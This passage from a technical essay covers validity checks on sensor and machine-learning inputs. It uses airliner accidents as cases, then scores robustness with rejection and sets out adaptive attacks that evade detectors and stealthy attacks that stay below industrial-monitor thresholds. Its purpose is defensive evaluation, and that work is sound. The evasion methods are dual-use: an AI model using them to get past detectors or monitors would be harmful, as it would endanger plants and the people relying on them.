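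That would probably have been a safe response here. On the previous evening's flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, the aircraft had the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. When he switched it on again a few minutes later, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again, and the crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

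A similar accident followed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings gives angle-of-attack readings of 74.5° on the left and 15.3° on the right. In that case a simple range test might have been enough to catch the left reading, because an airliner that has just taken off normally is very unlikely to be flying at that angle.

### When the crew has to cope

Lion Air 610 had some checks on its sensor readings. The false angle-of-attack reading also affected the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display, and the aircraft compared both with the first officer's instruments. Soon after take-off, it displayed a warning that the airspeeds disagreed, with 164 knots on the left and 173 on the right. A warning about altitude followed.

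These warnings were correct, but they showed the crew the consequences of the fault instead of its cause. A separate warning for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors was not available on this aircraft, so the crew of the previous flight had reported problems with airspeed and altitude. According to KNKT, the engineers could have fixed the fault only by following the procedure for the missing warning.

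A warning leaves people to solve the problem, and they may have little time. The captain of flight 610 asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer could not find at first. The first officer began reading it aloud about four and a half minutes after the airspeed warning, and ten seconds later MCAS started to push the nose down. The flight recorder shows that MCAS did this 17 times in just over four minutes, and that the pilots countered it each time by adjusting the tail in the other direction. Meanwhile, the first officer was also working through the checklist and answering instructions from air traffic control.

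The crew did not recognise that the tail surface was moving on its own, a fault that called for a different checklist. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The previous crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. Two crews are too few to show how much this helped. Still, a safety assessment that relies on pilots to notice a fault should take into account that one of these crews handled it and the other did not.

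In Ethiopia, according to the preliminary findings, the crew switched off the electric motor but then could not adjust the tail by hand. Switching off a function that acts on false readings may come too late if the function has already put the aircraft in a dangerous position.

When the false values began, the Qantas aircraft's autopilot disconnected and the captain took over without difficulty. But the false data also set off repeated warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly or too fast, and the crew could not silence them. The captain compared his display with the other instruments and flew by those. After the second dive, the automatic adjustment of the tail also stopped working because the flight computers that normally control it had all registered faults. The crew landed safely at the nearest suitable airport 47 minutes later.

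In each of these cases, the outcome depended on what the system did after it detected something wrong. The same applies to a check on a machine-learning model when the fallback is a person. That person has to be able to tell which reading is false and what the system has already done with it, and needs enough time to act.

### What a few cases say about frequency

These accidents show that, in practice, a check can have a gap, a comparison can be missing, and a correct warning can leave people with a task they cannot complete in time. They do not show how often each failure occurs, because investigators report in detail on flights that end badly and rarely on the many flights where a check removes a false reading.

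KNKT's report gives an idea of how many cases never become accidents. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker, a device that warns of a stall by shaking the pilot's controls, had activated. The crew returned to the airport on 21 of them, diverted on three and continued to their destination on five. The outcome of the remaining flight is unknown. The only 737 MAX flight on the list is the one from Denpasar. The list does not include the total number of flights, so it can't be used to calculate a rate, and it may omit events that nobody reported.

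A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, even when the number of flight hours is known. One event in 28 million hours is within the regulators' limit of one per ten million hours for an accident of this severity. But it is statistically compatible with any true rate from about one per billion hours to one per five million hours, and the higher rate is twice the limit. The ATSB's conclusion that the flaw was acceptably rare is therefore plausible, but one event cannot confirm it.

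There is even less evidence for cars. Wang and colleagues tested five functions in four cars but did not measure how often vehicles on the road encounter altered signs or reject genuine ones. Accident reports would also be a poor guide to false rejections. When the detector in Melbourne rejected genuine counts during the pandemic, nobody was hurt, and researchers discovered the problem only by reviewing the records afterward.

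This evidence also cannot establish how many deployed machine-learning systems check their inputs at all. The survey of car manuals covers one function in one industry and includes only what manufacturers choose to mention. A better estimate would require operators to disclose which checks they run, how many readings those checks reject and what happens after a rejection. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers already keep some records of this kind, which is why the ATSB could compare one accident with 28 million hours of flight.

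## How to measure the robustness of a system that can reject inputs

When a system rejects an altered input, its evaluator must decide whether the attack failed. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 genuine inputs correctly. For 700 of them, an unconstrained attack finds an altered version that the model gets wrong. The system's validity check rejects 560 of these altered inputs and accepts the other 140. The system's robustness is 86% if the evaluator counts the 560 rejections as failed attacks and 30% if the evaluator counts them as successful ones, and other scoring rules can give other figures.

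### The competing rules

An evaluator can ignore the check and test the model alone. The attack changed 700 of the 1,000 outputs, so the model's robustness is 30%. This figure describes the system only when the check is off.

Another rule counts every rejection of an altered input as safe. Only the 140 accepted inputs count against the system, so its robustness appears to be 86%. This rule suits a system that can easily do without a reading, such as a weather station that needs only four of its six samples a minute. As in Tramèr's definition of a robust detector, rejecting an unaltered input still counts as an error.

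The strictest rule counts every rejection as a failure, which suits a system with no acceptable fallback. All 700 inputs count against the system under this rule, since each has an altered version that the system either rejects or gets wrong. Some of the other 300 may also count, because the attack searched for wrong outputs, not rejections, and could have missed altered versions that the model would classify correctly but the check rejects. Robustness is therefore at most 30%. At the three-pipe junction, it would be zero if the attacker could overwrite any reading with −1.

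Often a rejection does some harm, but less than a wrong output. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) describes medical diagnosis and finance as fields where a rejection does little harm compared with a mistake. In such cases, an evaluator can set the penalty for each rejection to a fixed fraction of the penalty for a wrong output.

### Why filtering after the attack overstates robustness

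The 86% figure is misleading even if rejections are harmless, because the search did not account for the check, as with the filtered attacks on network data. For many of the 560 inputs, a slightly less extreme change might have passed the check and still fooled the model.

The pump model from the discussion of proofs shows how this happens. It estimates the outflow as twice the total inflow minus the outflow reading, and stops the pump if the estimate exceeds 11.8 litres per second. Suppose the plant runs only the balance test, the genuine readings are 4 and 6 for the inflows and 10 for the outflow, and the attacker may change each by up to 1.3. The attack that maximises the estimate chooses 5.3, 7.3 and 8.7, giving 16.5. These readings are out of balance by 3.9, so the test rejects them, and an evaluator who filters the results would call the input safe. But the attacker can instead choose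 5.3, 6.3 and 11.3, which are out of balance by only 0.3. The test accepts these readings, and the pump stops because the estimate is 11.9.

In the larger example, suppose the evaluator reruns the attack, restricted to the accepted set, and finds wrong outputs for 350 inputs, all among the original 700. If rejections are harmless, robustness is 65%. If a forced rejection counts as a tenth of a wrong output, the other 350 inputs add the equivalent of 35 failures, and robustness falls to 61.5%.

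| How the evaluator scores the system | Failures found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check | 700 | 30% |
| Treats rejections as safe and filters after the attack | 140 | 86% |
| Treats rejections as safe and searches the accepted set | 350 | 65% |
| Counts each forced rejection as a tenth of a failure | At least 385 | At most 61.5% |
| Counts each forced rejection as a failure | At least 700 | At most 30% |

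Even the 65% is an upper limit, because a better search could find more than 350.

Filtering causes another problem if the evaluator also removes the rejected samples from the total. If the check accepted everything else, 440 samples would remain, 140 of them errors, which gives a robustness of 68%. That is close to 65% only by coincidence. An attack that produced more rejected samples would leave a smaller total, so the measured robustness depends on how many samples are rejected as well as on the system.

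### Letting the size of the change decide

A rejection is harder to justify when the attacker has barely changed the input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving system that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign. A person may then have to adjust the speed, and if the alteration was tiny, the system could have read the sign correctly.

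Their measure, robust error with rejection, lets the evaluator choose which rejections to excuse. As before, $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Rejecting a change no larger than $\alpha\epsilon$ counts as an error, while rejecting a larger one does not. A wrong output counts as an error for any change up to $\epsilon$. The measure is the share of inputs for which the attacker can cause either kind of error:

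$$R(\alpha) = \Pr\big[\,f(x') = \bot \text{ for some } x' \in B_{\alpha\epsilon}(x), \ \text{ or } \ f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x'' \in B_{\epsilon}(x)\,\big]$$

Here $\bot$ stands for a rejection, $y$ is the correct label, and $B_r(x)$ contains every input within distance $r$ of the genuine input $x$.

When $\alpha = 0$, the set $B_{\alpha\epsilon}(x)$ contains only $x$, so the system may reject any altered input, but rejecting a genuine one is an error. When $\alpha = 1$, every rejection counts as an error, as in the strictest rule above.

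Consider one input with $\epsilon = 1$. Suppose no altered version both passes the check and fools the model, and the nearest version that the system rejects is at distance 0.3. This input counts as an error exactly when $\alpha$ is 0.3 or more. Averaging the errors over all inputs gives a curve that never falls as $\alpha$ grows.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve, because the cost of a rejection varies between applications and the evaluator may not know it. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 for a change of size $\epsilon$. The input above then costs 0.7, which is also the area under its step from 0.3 to 1. More generally, if $\ell(r)$ is the cost of rejecting a change of size $r$, the total cost of wrong outputs and rejections is

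$$L = -\int_0^1 R(\alpha)\, d\ell(\alpha\epsilon),$$

provided that $\ell$ falls from 1 to 0 without ever rising, and does so smoothly almost everywhere. Someone who deploys the system later can insert their own costs without repeating the attacks.

### How the curve changes a ranking

Chen and colleagues tested CCAT (Stutz and colleagues, 2020) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. CCAT trains a classifier to be less confident about altered images, and rejects images below a confidence threshold. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, CCAT was 75.5% robust if rejecting altered images didn't count as an error. But for 99.3% of the images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

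The group's own method, CPR, starts with an ordinary classifier and searches close to each image for one that the classifier labels differently. If the search finds one, CPR rejects the image. The table compares both methods with CPR's classifier alone, which never rejects anything. It gives the robust error in percent for changes of up to 0.3.

| $\alpha$ | Rejection is an error for changes up to | CCAT | CPR | Same classifier as CPR, no rejection |
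|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 15.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 92.6 | 3.9 | 15.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 100 | 4.0 | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 100 | 4.3 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 100 | At least 87.7 | 15.3 |

At $\alpha = 0$, CCAT looks almost as good as the classifier without rejection, but the next row shows that an attacker could make CCAT reject nearly any image with a tiny change. CPR is the best of the three when larger changes can be rejected without penalty, but far worse than the classifier without rejection when rejecting them is penalized. Reporting only $\alpha = 0$ or only $\alpha = 1$ would have hidden one of these facts.

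An example shows why CPR's curve stays low and then rises. Suppose every genuine input lies at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\epsilon$ from the boundary between two classes, and the system rejects everything within $\tfrac{1}{4}\epsilon$ of that boundary. After a change of less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon$, the input is still more than $\tfrac{1}{4}\epsilon$ from the boundary, so the system accepts it and classifies it correctly. A change of up to $\epsilon$ can move the input at most $\tfrac{1}{4}\epsilon$ past the boundary, where the system rejects it. Within this limit, the attacker can therefore force rejections with large changes but cannot cause a wrong output.

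### When size is the wrong measure of cost

Chen and colleagues assume that a rejection does less harm when the change is larger, because strongly altered images are often hard to classify anyway. They note that the harm could also depend on the input. For instruments, it may hardly depend on the size of the change. At the junction, whether an attacker overwrites a reading with −1 or −100, the system rejects it and the operator loses that reading.

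For a controller, the length of the interruption probably matters more, because the readings it holds go out of date. An evaluator could adapt the curve by counting a series of rejections as a failure only if it lasts longer than $T$ seconds, and plotting the share of failures against $T$. The acceptable limit would depend on the process, for instance on how quickly a tank fills while the controller relies on old readings.

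### Attacks designed for the check

Every score above depends on how well the attack searches. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack must be designed after the defence is complete and restricted only by the stated limits on the attacker. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

Past evaluations show why this is necessary. The ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* all failed once the attacker took them into account. Later developers often tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented 13 published defences that had been tested this way. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

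Another example is CCAT, which Chen and colleagues tested on photographs of house numbers, with changes twice as large as those in training. Its robustness was 62.3% under the kind of attack its developers had used, when rejections did not count as errors. CCAT rejects images that it classifies with low confidence, so Chen's group then searched for images that it would mislabel with high confidence, trying each wrong label in turn. Robustness fell to 9.1%, and to 5.5% when the group combined several attacks.

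A yes-or-no check can also obstruct a search without making the system safer. Most attacks make small changes to the input, following a slope towards a wrong output. The check's answer stays "rejected" until the input crosses the threshold, so it gives the search no slope to follow, and an evaluator whose attack gets stuck may mistake that failure for robustness. An attacker can get round this by using the number that the check compares with the threshold. At the junction, for example, the search could penalise any residual above the threshold, so that each step brings the readings closer to balance.

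Newer work applies some of these lessons. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers detectors from one neural network to another, and its final evaluation uses attacks that try to cause a wrong output and avoid detection at the same time. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, confirming that the altered inputs stay within the permitted limits, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Without the success rate, a reader can't tell whether the detector is strong or the attack was weak. Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers is another way to check results that seem too good.

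Forced rejections need their own adaptive attack, because the attack that is best at causing wrong outputs may be poor at triggering the check. Chen and colleagues tried three such attacks on CPR, counting every rejection as an error. The first searched for images that received a given label while a close neighbour did not. Under this attack, the system in the table was 65.8% robust. The second made the classifier unsure about both the image and its neighbour, and reduced robustness to 12.3%. But when CPR used a classifier trained in a different way, the first attack was stronger, reducing robustness to 0.4%, compared with 5.1% for the second.

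Because different attacks succeed on different inputs, the 2018 paper recommends using the most successful attack for each input. Suppose a second attack on the invented system finds wrong outputs for 300 inputs, including 200 that the earlier attack also found. Together the attacks succeed on 450 inputs, so robustness is 55%, compared with 65% and 70% when each attack is used alone.

### Worst undetected damage

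Counting wrong outputs works for labels, but the harm from a false sensor reading can range from negligible to severe. Researchers who study industrial detectors often plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, using the same attacks at every threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) shows that this plot is useless against an adaptive attacker, who designs a new attack to stay just below each threshold. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold.

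One demonstration used a room-sized water-treatment plant where a controller adds acid to keep the water's pH close to 7. A detector based on a linear model caught every attack in the first round, including several random ones, so an ordinary evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%. The researchers then designed attacks to stay below the detector's threshold. Against a more detailed linear model, these attacks took less than three minutes to bring the pH below 5, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's filters. Against a non-linear model with more terms, they took just over five minutes.

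The group instead plots the worst damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces this damage but makes false alarms more frequent. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same expected time between false alarms.

At the junction, for example, raising the threshold cut false alarms from one every 100 seconds to about one a day. It also increased the largest undetected change to a single meter's reading by about two thirds. The attack margin in Melbourne compares the damage with and without the conservation law at only one point on the horizontal axis.

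### Tests with and without a memory

Urbina and colleagues used the plot to compare two kinds of test. A stateless test looks at each residual $r_k$ on its own, as the junction's test does. A stateful test keeps a running total $S_k$ of the amounts by which the residuals exceed an allowance $b$:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b)$$

It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold and then starts again from zero.

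Suppose the junction's residual is 0.25 every second. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.3 never raises an alarm. A stateful test with an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 1 adds 0.15 each second and raises an alarm after seven seconds. To stay undetected indefinitely, an attacker must keep the residual at about 0.1, and so can change one meter's reading by an average of at most 0.17 litres per second, compared with 0.52 under the stateless test. With the measurement errors assumed earlier, the stateful test's false alarms come many hours apart, while the stateless test raises one about every six minutes.

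The group found a similar advantage in a real tank. A controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports a water level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so the tank overflows if the difference reaches 0.3 metres before the inlet closes. The stateless test prevented this only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms, while the stateful test prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

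That is still more than eight false alarms a day, which a plant operator might not accept. The estimate is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, when only about three alarms would be expected. Each attack made the largest change it could at every step, and changes chosen with later steps in mind might do more harm.

No single experiment measures both false alarms and the effects of attacks well. According to Urbina and colleagues, recordings from a working plant give the most reliable false-alarm figures, but researchers usually can't attack such a plant. In a simulation they can try any attack, but the false alarms are less realistic. A testbed falls between the two. The group could not test undetected attacks on the pumps in its testbed because switching them on and off rapidly would have damaged the equipment, so it used a simulation instead. In the simulations,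 the damage from undetected attacks also depended heavily on the software controlling the process, so a test of the detector alone can't predict it.

### From a false-alarm rate to a number of alarms

A false-alarm rate means little without the number of decisions behind it. One monitor that makes a decision every hour makes 720 decisions in a 30-day month. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore causes

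$$0.01 \times 24 \times 30 = 7.2$$

false alarms, or about seven a month. Fifty such monitors would cause 360, or twelve a day. If a single monitor makes a decision every 30 seconds, the same 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, as Blakely calculates.

Even two detectors that watch the same data can produce scores at different rates. One of Blakely's neural networks produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scored every sample. At the same false-alarm rate per score, it would interrupt the operators about a twentieth as often. Urbina and colleagues prefer to measure the time between false alarms, partly because stateful tests do not decide at fixed intervals.

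The number of real attacks matters too. Seven false alarms a month come to nearly 90 a year. If the plant is attacked once a year and the monitor raises one alarm for the attack, only about one alarm in 90 is real. Operators may well stop investigating alarms, and then the monitor would not protect the plant even if it detected every attack.

The false-alarm rate that engineers aim for can also differ from the rate that operators experience. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues set their initial threshold with a method that guarantees a maximum false-alarm rate if later hours resemble the ones used to set it. They describe this guarantee as an idealised target because pedestrian traffic changes with the seasons. Blakely estimated false-alarm rates on the detectors' training data, so the estimates may be lower than the rates on new data. Blakely suggests holding back a block of data to measure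 this effect, but did not do so.

A system's rejection rate can also exceed its target because of how the target is defined. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set each method to reject about 5% of the genuine images that it classified correctly. One comparison method then rejected 13% of all genuine test images. It would have misclassified about half of these, so rejecting them may have been sensible, but an operator would have to deal with the full 13%.

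### What to report

A robustness figure for a system with a validity check is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports:

- the constraints that the attack had to satisfy, and whether they came from a physical law, from experts or from data, because learned constraints can exclude attacks that are possible;
- the accepted set of the deployed system, including every threshold and the rule for accepting readings again after a rejection, which is where the filter on Qantas flight 72 failed;
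- what the attacker knows and controls, such as the model, the thresholds and particular meters, and how long each attack searched;
- the false-alarm rate on genuine data that played no part in setting the thresholds, converted into alarms per day or month, with unusual periods included;
- the share of inputs for which any of the attacks causes an undetected error or, where harm has a size, the worst undetected damage;
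- the share of inputs for which the attacker can force a rejection, how large a change this takes, and how long the attacker can keep it up;
- the fallback after a rejection, including what a person would have to do and how much time they would have;
- the effect on the whole system, such as whether the tank overflows, or whether a car misses a sign during its entire approach and not only in single frames.
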